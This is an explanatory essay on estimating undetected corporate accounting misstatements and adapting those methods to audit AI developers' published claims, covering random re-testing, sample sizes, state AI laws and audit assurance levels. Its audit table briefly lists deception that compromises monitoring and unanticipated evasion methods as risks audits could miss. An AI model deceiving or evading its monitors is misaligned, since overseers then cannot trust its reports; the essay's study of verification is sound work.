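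The ceiling of 15% is well above the result of dividing 0.5% by 30%, which is less than 2%, because that division is valid only if detection is equally likely everywhere. Suppose the caught rate is 0.5% in two equally large groups of companies, with detection probabilities of 55% and 5%. The average detection probability is 30%, but the misstatement rates are 0.9% and 10%, which average 5.5%. Companies that are unlikely to get caught can therefore account for most of the hidden cases, and researchers also know the least about them.

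### Working back from a CEO's incentives

Zakolyukina used a *structural model*, a description of how people make a decision, with its numbers chosen so that its predictions match the data. In the model, a CEO's pay and career depend on the company's share price, and each year the CEO decides how much to misstate earnings. A misstatement raises the share price until the next earnings report, so the CEO benefits from leaving while the price is inflated. But old misstatements reverse over time, and if the company has to restate its earnings, the CEO may lose the job and some retirement wealth.

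Zakolyukina calculated the best strategy for such a CEO under many combinations of detection probability and penalty. The estimates are the values that made the simulated CEOs' behavior best match actual restatements, pay and share prices from 2003 to 2010. Some restatements correct honest mistakes, so Zakolyukina treated misstatements as more likely to be intentional when they involved more serious problems, such as recording revenue incorrectly.

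For revenue misstatements, the estimated detection probability is 2.95% a year. The chance of escaping for five years is 0.9705 multiplied by itself five times, so the chance of detection over that period is

1 − (1 − 0.0295)⁵ ≈ 13.9%

Zakolyukina estimates that a CEO who misstates earnings has a 13.91% chance of being detected within five years. The average penalty is 8.53% of the CEO's retirement wealth, so even if every detected CEO paid it, the expected cost over five years would be only about 1.2% of that wealth. Because the expected cost is so low, 60% of the CEOs in the model misstate earnings at least once.

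The method uses how much each CEO stood to gain, which the Andersen experiment and the bivariate probit ignore. It also assumes that CEOs weigh their options roughly as the model describes. In Zakolyukina's model, the only downside to misstating is the penalty for getting caught. If some real CEOs stay honest because they dislike lying, the model can explain their restraint only by a higher expected penalty.

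An earlier version of the paper, *Measuring intentional manipulation* (Zakolyukina, 2012), gives a sense of how much such choices matter. It put the probability of detection at 9%, the average loss at 1.5% of the manager's wealth and the share of companies manipulating at 63%. The estimated share hardly changed between versions, but the estimated loss did. However, the two versions may not measure wealth in the same way.

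### Two checkers and their overlap

*Capture–recapture* comes from ecology. To estimate the number of fish in a lake, a researcher catches some, marks them and releases them, then sees what share of a later catch is marked. The same reasoning works for errors if two people check the same documents independently.

Suppose one checker finds 20 errors and another finds 15, with 5 in common. The second checker found 5 of the first one's 20, or a quarter. If that checker finds a quarter of all errors, then 15 is a quarter of the total, and the total is 60:

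N = (20 × 15) / 5 = 60

Together they found 30 different errors, so the estimated total of 60 implies that another 30 remain undetected. The estimate is imprecise because it depends on an overlap of only 5 errors. The estimated total would be 100 with an overlap of 3, and about 38 with an overlap of 8. Chapman's version of the formula, which corrects for small samples, gives a total of 55, with a standard error of about 14.

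More checking would reduce this uncertainty but not the bias that arises when both checkers look for the same things. In the extreme case where both check only the arithmetic, the formula estimates only the number of arithmetic errors. The documents could contain 100 errors of other kinds without changing the result.

A weaker tendency for checkers to notice the same errors also lowers the estimate. Suppose there are 100 errors, 50 easy to spot and 50 hard, and each checker independently finds 60% of the easy ones and 10% of the hard ones.

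| | Easy errors | Hard errors | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| True number | 50 | 50 | 100 |
| Found by each checker | 30 | 5 | 35 |
| Found by both | 18 | 0.5 | 18.5 |

The estimate is 35 × 35 / 18.5, or about 66, so a third of the errors disappear from the total. In general, if the checkers' chances of finding an error have averages p and q across all errors, the estimate is approximately

N × pq / (pq + Cov)

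where Cov is the covariance between the two checkers' chances. It is positive when errors that are easy for one checker are also easy for the other. If the checkers specialize in different kinds of error, it is negative and the estimate is too high. In the example, if the second checker instead found 10% of the first group and 60% of the second, they would have only 6 errors in common and the estimate would be 204.

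For corporate misstatements, estimates based on the overlap between checkers are probably too low. The SEC and private lawyers both favor cases with large investor losses, and each can learn of a case from the other. Treating them as independent would make it look as if they had missed few misstatements. The same problem would arise if two outside testers both checked only an AI developer's most prominent scores.

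### Why the estimates disagree

Backdated stock options allow a more direct check on detection. *Revealing Corporate Financial Misreporting* (Curtis, Donelson and Hopkins, 2019) used public information to identify companies that had, with at least 95% probability, materially misstated earnings through backdating. Only 11.5% of them later restated, as did 16.1% of those that passed a stricter 99% test. Wrongly identified companies cannot explain such low rates, because removing 5% of the 95% group as innocent would raise its rate only to about 12%.

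The press covered backdating extensively, so these companies' boards had ample warning. The low rate therefore seems to reflect unwillingness to investigate or admit the problem more than difficulty in finding it. Companies that restated were larger and had more independent boards, and their chief financial officers were less likely to have taken part in the backdating.

*The prevalence and price distorting effects of undetected financial misrepresentation* (Alawadhi, Karpoff and colleagues, 2020) estimates an even lower probability of official penalties. The paper uses a model that predicts misconduct from enforcement cases to estimate that, in an average year, 22.3% of companies misrepresent their finances in ways that regulators could penalize. Such violations last 3.1 years on average, so about 7.2% of companies begin one each year. Regulators eventually penalize 3.5% of those.

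| Study | What it counts | Detection probability | Estimated prevalence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dyck and colleagues | Restatements, excluding clerical errors | 0.34 within about two years | 41% of large companies a year |
| Dyck and colleagues | SEC enforcement releases | 0.52 within about two years | 5% to 8% of large companies a year |
| Hahn and colleagues | SEC enforcement releases | 0.30, assumed | At most 15% of companies |
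| Zakolyukina | Intentional misstatements of earnings | 0.03 a year, 0.14 over five years | 60% of CEOs at least once |
| Curtis and colleagues | Backdated stock options | 0.12 to 0.16 | Not estimated |
| Alawadhi and colleagues | Misconduct open to official penalties | 0.035 eventually | 22% of companies a year |

Some of the disagreement arises because the estimates cover different periods. Zakolyukina's 60% is the share of CEOs who misstate at least once, so it should be higher than a yearly rate. The detection probabilities also cover different periods. Converting Zakolyukina's to two years gives 5.8%, which is still about a sixth of the figure from the Andersen experiment. The remaining gap may be partly because the two studies count different things, as an honest mistake may be easier to find than a misstatement that a CEO is trying to hide.

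A detection probability from one study is safe to use only with a count of the same kind of misstatement over the same period. For example, dividing the 4% of companies that restate each year by Zakolyukina's yearly detection probability of 2.95% gives an impossible prevalence of 136%. The 4% includes many honest errors, while the 2.95% applies to intentional misstatements of revenue.

The estimates of 0.52 and 0.035 for official penalties are harder to reconcile. Dyck and colleagues expect their figure to be too high, because the SEC had little to gain from bringing cases linked to a defunct auditor. The scrutiny of Andersen's clients may therefore have exposed only some of the cases that could have led to enforcement. The estimate by Alawadhi and colleagues may be too low, because their model identifies companies that resemble known offenders. Some of those companies may have done nothing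 wrong, and counting them as undetected offenders would lower the estimated detection probability.

Two estimates may agree only because they share an assumption. Hahn and colleagues note that their ceiling of 15% fits an earlier version of the Andersen study, which put the prevalence at between about 5% and 15%. But they had assumed a detection probability of 30%, close to the one-third that Dyck and colleagues estimate. Hahn and colleagues acknowledge that the data contain limited information, so studies that fill the gap with similar assumptions will reach similar conclusions.

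The Andersen experiment has the most transparent assumptions, and its main flaw, incomplete scrutiny, biases the estimate in a known direction. The backdating study supports the view that the probability of detection is often well below one-third. For intentional misstatements, a researcher should therefore show results for a range of detection probabilities, from perhaps 0.1 to 0.4. If 3% of companies are caught, that range implies that between 7.5% and 30% misstate their accounts, a wide estimate but much more informative than the 3% alone.

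### A few very large frauds

These methods estimate how many misstatements exist, but not how large they are. Size is harder to estimate because a few misstatements account for most of the total amount misstated. *Fraud Power Laws* (Cheynel, Cianciaruso and Zhou, 2024) examined 1,173 restatements from 2005 to 2021 that probably corrected deliberate overstatements of income. When each misstatement was measured relative to the company's total assets, the largest 20% made up 92% of the total.

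The sizes approximately follow a *power law*. For large values of x, the share of misstatements bigger than x is

Pr(size > x) ≈ C × x^(−0.65)

where C is a constant. The exponent determines how quickly large cases become rare. Here a tenfold increase in size reduces the frequency only to 10^(−0.65), or 22%. For every 100 misstatements above a given large size, about 22 are more than ten times that size and 5 are more than a hundred times.

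With an exponent this small, the distribution has no finite average. The average of a positive quantity equals the area under the curve Pr(size > x), and for a power law that area is infinite whenever the exponent is 1 or less. Real misstatements cannot be infinitely large, but the average in a sample still depends mainly on its few largest cases and tends to grow with the sample. With an exponent of 0.65, ten times as many cases would typically make the average about 3.5 times as large. Adding one case the size of Enron can change the average more than adding hundreds of ordinary cases, whereas the median is far more stable.

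Cheynel and colleagues attribute large frauds to what managers learn from not getting caught. A manager does not know whether the company's monitor, such as its auditor, is effective. The manager starts with a small misstatement. If nobody notices, the manager becomes more confident that the monitor is ineffective and tries a larger one.

Stronger detection can even make this worse. Suppose a manager thinks there is a 50% chance that the monitor is effective, and an ineffective monitor never catches anything. If an effective monitor catches 30% of frauds, one undetected fraud lowers the manager's estimate to 41%. If it catches 90%, one undetected fraud lowers the estimate to 9%, and the manager can proceed with much less fear of being caught.

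If this account is right, the chance of detection falls the longer a fraud survives, because the surviving frauds are increasingly those with ineffective monitors. Extending Zakolyukina's 2.95% a year over a long period would overstate how many frauds are eventually detected. The size of detected frauds would also be a poor estimate of the size of hidden ones. Some hidden frauds are still small because they have only just begun, while others have grown for years under a monitor that will never catch them. Multiplying the estimated number of hidden frauds by the average size of detected ones could therefore give a total that is far too high or far too low.

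## How could a sound study of AI developers' reports be built?

Suppose two AI developers each publish 200 claims about their models. One keeps its models closed and later corrects 6 of its claims. The other releases its models' weights, so that anyone can run them, and later corrects 12. Outsiders can check the open models far more easily, so their developer's errors are more likely to come to light, and its 12 corrections don't necessarily mean it made twice as many mistakes.

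| | Closed developer | Open developer |
|---|---|---|
| Claims published | 200 | 200 |
| Claims corrected | 6 (3%) | 12 (6%) |
| Detection probability | 10% | 40% |
| Implied misstatements | 60 (30%) | 30 (15%) |

With these detection probabilities, the ranking reverses. The closed developer comes out worse whenever its detection probability is less than half the open developer's. The small counts also add uncertainty. Even if a researcher knew both detection probabilities exactly, the 95% intervals would run from about 11% to 64% for the closed developer and from 8% to 26% for the open one.

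A study that only collects corrections can't show which developer misstates more. It also has to measure how often misstatements are caught, and the most direct way is to re-test claims that nobody has questioned.

### What is different about AI

Accounting researchers can compare thousands of companies, but only a handful of companies build the most capable AI models. With so few, a statistical model can't reliably separate the tendency to misstate from the chance of getting caught, and one company's habits can determine the result.

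AI also has no common reporting standard. Accounting rules specify how to measure profit, so an auditor can identify a figure that breaks them. No such rule sets how many attempts a model gets at a hacking challenge or how much computing power it may use. Until a developer states its settings, nobody can tell whether many of its scores are correct.

Claims about AI models also go out of date quickly. Xerox corrected its 1997 accounts in 2002, but an AI developer has little reason to correct a score for a model it has already replaced. Once the developer withdraws a closed model, outsiders can no longer re-run the test. A lack of corrections is therefore weak evidence that old claims were accurate.

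AI developers mostly decide who sees their training records, for how long and on what terms, whereas a listed company must let an auditor examine its books. Where outsiders can test freely, they concentrate on famous models, so a small developer's exaggerated score may go uncorrected because nobody cares enough to check it.

### A list of claims fixed at release

The study needs a complete list of claims, compiled before anyone knows which are wrong. Researchers who chose the claims later would tend to notice the ones that had already caused controversy. On release day, they would save copies of the system card, the launch announcement and the model's download page, and list every factual statement about capability or safety as a numbered entry. Each entry would record the exact wording, the kind of claim, any reported value and any stated settings. Two people would code each document separately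 and settle their differences by a written rule.

No one may delete an entry, even if the developer deletes the claim. The researchers can publish a *hash* of the list, a short code computed from the file that changes if the file is altered. Readers can then confirm that the list hasn't changed.

Archived copies of the developer's pages would reveal silent revisions. OpenAI changed Astra's published hallucination rate between two snapshots taken more than two hours apart, so the study should save a copy every few minutes on launch day, then daily for a month and weekly after that. Software can flag every difference, and the researchers can classify each one using the coding scheme for restatements.

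The list should also track which subjects developers stop discussing. A comment on *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does* warns that a ban on misleading statements gives companies an incentive to avoid talking about catastrophic risk. Suppose a developer makes 200 claims, 30 of them wrong, and then drops 20 doubtful ones, 10 of them wrong. Its error rate falls from 15% to 11%, although none of the remaining claims has become more accurate.

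### Re-testing a random sample

Researchers would then draw claims at random and re-test them. They could sample safety claims at a higher rate than capability claims, as long as they record each claim's chance of selection and weight the results accordingly.

Suppose the list contains 800 capability claims and 200 safety claims. The researchers test 80 of each and find 4 wrong capability claims and 12 wrong safety claims. Each tested capability claim represents 10 on the list, and each tested safety claim represents 2.5, so the estimated number of errors is

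4 × 10 + 12 × 2.5 = 70

That is 7% of the 1,000 claims. The unweighted rate in the sample, 16 out of 160, would have given 10%.

The same sample provides an estimate of the detection probability. If developers had publicly corrected 14 of the 1,000 claims before the draw, about 14 of the estimated 70 errors, or 20%, had been detected. The researchers need to count corrections before they start testing, because their own findings will prompt new ones. The estimate is rough, since the 95% interval for the number of errors runs from about 32 to 108, which puts the detection probability between 13% and 44%. The estimate also assumes that the re-tests find every error in the sample. If they miss some, the true number of errors is higher and the detection probability lower.

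Two evaluators should test each selected claim without sharing results. Each would run the test with the developer's setup and again with its own, to separate reporting errors from differences in setup. Ideally, neither would see the developer's score before submitting its own. An evaluator that gets 74% and knows the developer reported 80% may search for faults in its harness, while one that gets 80% probably won't. Many scores are too well known to hide, so evaluators should also log every run, including the ones they discard.

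Brundage and colleagues recommend pre-registration, which means publishing the questions, measures and criteria for success before seeing any results. For this study, the most important rule to set in advance is how large a gap counts as a misstatement. If the researchers flag every score that exceeds the independent one by more than two standard errors, they will wrongly flag about 11 of every 500 accurate claims. Having a second evaluator confirm each flag helps, but a developer that published a lucky run could still fail both comparisons.

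The rules should also cover claims that nobody can test. If a developer refuses access, the researchers should record the refusal and calculate the result twice, first assuming the claim is right and then assuming it is wrong. Dropping such claims would let a developer improve its record by blocking tests of its most doubtful statements.

### Could a burst of scrutiny replace random testing?

Dyck and colleagues estimated the detection rate without a random sample by using the scrutiny that followed Arthur Andersen's collapse. An AI version would need an event that exposes nearly all the errors in one group of claims and leaves scrutiny of a comparison group unchanged. Both groups would need to have had the same error rate before the event, and the developers must not have expected the scrutiny when they made the claims.

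| Event | Advantage | Main problem |
|---|---|---|
| A developer releases a model's weights | Anyone can re-run the tests for years | The developer chooses to release them and usually knows this when it publishes its claims |
| A government agency evaluates a model | Skilled testers examine it closely | The agency chooses the model and may not re-run most of the developer's tests |
| A new leaderboard opens | It covers many developers at once | It tests new tasks, not old claims, and may leave no comparison group |
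| Someone finds a flaw in a shared test | Developers did not foresee it | The flaw causes errors, so the affected claims were wrong more often to begin with |

Releasing a model's weights is the closest a developer can come to fully opening its reported test scores to outside checks, but this doesn't hold for claims about how the model was trained. The best case to study would be a developer that unexpectedly released an old model's weights long after publishing the model's results. Even then, the developer might release only models whose claims it trusted.

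CAISI's evaluations show the limits of government scrutiny, because CAISI reproduced only a few of the developers' own scores and based most of its findings on other tests. An agency could improve on this by choosing models at random and retesting a random selection of each developer's claims, but it would then be carrying out the random study described above.

A safety incident also makes a poor natural experiment, because the company's own conduct prompts the scrutiny. The nearest equivalent to Andersen's collapse would be a scandal at an outside evaluator that many developers used. If the scandal did not involve most of those developers, their old claims would face new scrutiny for a reason unrelated to their honesty.

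Even a perfect event would probably involve few cases. Suppose the estimated detection probability is 0.33, based on 5 exposed errors in one group and 10 in the other. The 95% interval would run from about 0.11 to 0.97, which is too wide to be useful. By comparison, the Andersen study had 168 restatements.

### How many claims to test

If matched pairs are independent, the approximate number needed to detect an average bias is

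n = ((1.96 + 0.84) × σ / δ)²

Here σ is the standard deviation of the gaps and δ is the bias to detect. The 1.96 corresponds to a 5% significance level, and the 0.84 gives the study an 80% chance of detecting the bias if it exists.

| Source of the standard deviation | σ (points) | Pairs to detect a 1-point bias | Pairs to detect a 2-point bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Donahue's 194 pairs | 10.8 | 914 | 229 |
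| Two scores, each with a 3-point random error | 4.2 | 138 | 35 |
| Epoch's comparison on GPQA Diamond | 1.6 | 20 | 5 |

If gaps vary as much as they do in Donahue's dataset, a study needs roughly 900 independent pairs to detect a 1-point bias, more than four times as many as that dataset contains. Carefully matching the model version, prompt and tools could greatly reduce that number. The smallest figures are optimistic, because the formula understates the requirement for very small samples and Epoch used a simple multiple-choice test.

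Pairs from the same developer are not independent. If each of G developers supplies m pairs, and the gaps within a developer have a correlation of ρ, the standard error of the average gap is

σ × √((1 + (m − 1)ρ) / (Gm))

As m grows, this falls towards σ√(ρ/G) but never below it. With 20 developers, a correlation of 0.2 and Donahue's standard deviation, the minimum is 1.08 points. The study therefore could not reliably detect a bias smaller than about 3 points (2.8 times that minimum), however many claims the researchers tested.

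If careful matching gives a standard deviation of 1.6 and the correlation is the same, a study with 10 pairs from each of 10 developers could detect a bias of about 0.75 points, or 0.84 after correcting for the small number of developers.

This limit applies to conclusions about developers in general. A study that covers every leading developer, and is limited to their claims that year, doesn't need to account for which developers were sampled. It still needs to account for errors that affect all of one developer's results, such as a faulty connection to its service.

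Comparing two developers' error rates takes fewer tests than the 900 pairs would require. In the opening example, re-testing about 75 of each developer's 200 claims would give the researchers an 80% chance of distinguishing a 30% error rate from a 15% one, provided every re-test gave a clear answer.

### What the law requires

Researchers can re-test an open model without anyone's permission, but for closed models they depend on what developers choose to provide or must provide. As of December 2026, neither California's nor New York's law on frontier AI requires a developer to correct a published claim or have it independently tested.

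California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, forbids developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risks from their most capable models (*Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*). The ban exempts statements made in good faith that were reasonable under the circumstances. According to a California State Assembly analysis, lawmakers added this exemption while amending the bill. The section has no rule for what a developer should do when it later discovers that such a statement was wrong. Repeating the statement after that would be harder to defend as good faith.

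Large developers must summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk and state how far third-party evaluators were involved. A developer that used none can comply by saying so. Any large developer that materially changes its safety framework must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days, but this rule doesn't cover test results.

*Trust but Verify* (2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, says SB 53 relies on companies to manage and disclose risks but gives government bodies the power to verify what they disclose. The report concludes that California needs to strengthen its system for evaluating AI. SB 813, which the governor signed in September 2026, begins to do this by creating a voluntary framework for independent organizations that assess AI systems (Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial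 Intelligence Safety Risks*).

The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* has the same ban on misleading statements, the same exemption to it, and the same rule on disclosing third-party involvement. It takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. Fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. A developer that learns more about a safety incident after reporting it may amend its report but doesn't have to. From 2028, the state will publish anonymized incident totals, so researchers won't be able to connect an incident with the developer's earlier claims.

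The European Union's Code of Practice goes further, but it is voluntary. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), developers may show compliance with the EU's AI Act in other ways, and the European Commission's enforcement powers begin on August 2, 2026. The Code's July 2025 safety chapter commits signatories to use qualified independent evaluators, with some exceptions, and to update their safety reports if new evidence seriously undermines the reasoning. Those reports go to the EU's AI Office, so developers can update them without correcting what the public has read.

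Illinois has the strictest audit rule of the three states. Its law takes effect on January 1, 2027, and requires large developers to have an annual independent audit from January 1, 2028, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). Wilson Sonsini notes that the auditor will see unredacted documents. But the audit covers compliance with the law's section on safety frameworks, according to DLA Piper (2026). An auditor could confirm that a developer ran the tests it had promised without checking whether the published scores were right.

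A correction rule could be modeled on the SEC's Form 8-K. When a responsible officer concludes that readers should no longer rely on a published result, the company would have four business days to say so and to publish the old value, the new value and the cause. Developers would also have to publish their test settings and keep each model version available to approved evaluators for a fixed period after release. Evaluators also need legal protection, and *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) proposes safe harbors for them.

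### What audits could add

Audits could check the process claims that outside tests can't settle. Brundage and colleagues describe four levels of audit, which they call *AI Assurance Levels* (AALs). In January 2026 they gave these rough estimates of cost and timing. The dates for the top two levels depend on large investments being made soon.

| Level | Estimated cost | When feasible | What it could still miss |
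|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited assurance | $300,000 to $600,000 per audit | Already | Gaps between documents and practice; hidden training runs |
| AAL-2, moderate assurance | $1 million or more per audit | Early to mid-2026 | Problems in systems the auditor didn't sample; long-running concealment |
| AAL-3, high assurance | Several million dollars a year | Possibly early 2027 | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself |
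| AAL-4, very high assurance | Several million dollars a year | Possibly late 2027 | Evasion methods that nobody has anticipated |

AAL-2 is the lowest level that suits this study, because auditors at that level reproduce a sample of the company's internal tests. They assume that the areas they sample are representative. That assumption would be much safer if they chose the sample at random, and letting the company suggest what to examine would undermine it.

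Financial regulators face the same choice. The PCAOB mostly inspects audits that look risky, plus a smaller number chosen at random. Risk-based selection finds more problems per inspection, but it makes problems look more common than they are.

Suppose 200 of 1,000 audits look risky and 40% of those are deficient, compared with 10% of the other 800. The overall deficiency rate is then 16%. If a regulator inspects 90 risky audits and 10 random ones, it will find about 38% of them deficient, more than twice the overall rate, and the 10 random inspections are too few to estimate that rate well. If it instead inspects 50 of each, it will find only about 28 deficient audits, but it can use the random half to estimate the overall rate to within about 10 percentage points.

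An AI regulator could divide its effort in the same way. It would always test claims about the most dangerous capabilities and choose at random which other claims to test. Developers would then have a reason to be careful with every claim, because they couldn't predict which ones would be tested.

### Cost, secrecy and independence

Detailed investigations are expensive. In 2026, METR investigated an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a website that hosts AI models. According to *California is deciding who may verify AI*, the investigation used about $400,000 worth of access to OpenAI's models. Re-running difficult tests can also be expensive. Each of ARC Prize's runs of GPT-6 Astra with the adapter cost more than $17,000.

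But the study would need only a sample of claims, and many tests are much cheaper. Large developers could also afford the audits. New York defines a large developer as one with annual revenue above $500 million, so even a $1 million audit would cost less than 0.2% of revenue. Cost is a stronger objection for small developers, but a public fund could pay for their audits.

Secrecy is harder to deal with. Developers worry that auditors will leak trade secrets or model weights, and auditors worry that developers will learn their test questions. Brundage and colleagues suggest that auditors work on company premises or in secure computing environments that hide each side's material from the other. Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute have tried one such system, but only on small models that were not in commercial use. Researchers could publish each claim's result and its chance of being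 selected while keeping sensitive evidence private. Readers could then check the statistics but not every underlying judgement.

Some of those judgements will be open to dispute. When Illinois debated its law, TechNet, a technology trade group, objected that auditors would have to make "highly subjective determinations", according to CNHI's *Illinois bill regulating powerful AI models advances*. The concern is reasonable when auditors judge whether a company followed a vaguely worded framework, but it matters less when two evaluators re-test a numerical claim under rules published in advance.

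An evaluator may also depend on the company it is checking. OpenAI supplied the $400,000 of access for free, and METR used a model from the same family as the one involved in the incident. That doesn't show that METR's findings were biased, but an investigator who relies on such help has a reason not to displease the company. Brundage and colleagues say that payment should never depend on the result, and that even this is not enough if the auditor hopes to be hired again. Other industries often treat a client as a threat to independence when it supplies 10% or 15% of an auditor's fees. With so few leading AI companies, auditors may find it hard to stay below those limits.

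A shared fund would make evaluators less dependent on the developers whose claims they check. New York's law already charges large developers for the cost of administering it, and a similar charge could pay for evaluations. An independent body would assign evaluators to claims at random. Each evaluator would receive a similar mix of claims, which would also help identify lenient evaluators. If one evaluator found errors in 5% of its claims and another in 15%, and the samples were large enough to rule out chance, the difference would probably come from the evaluators.
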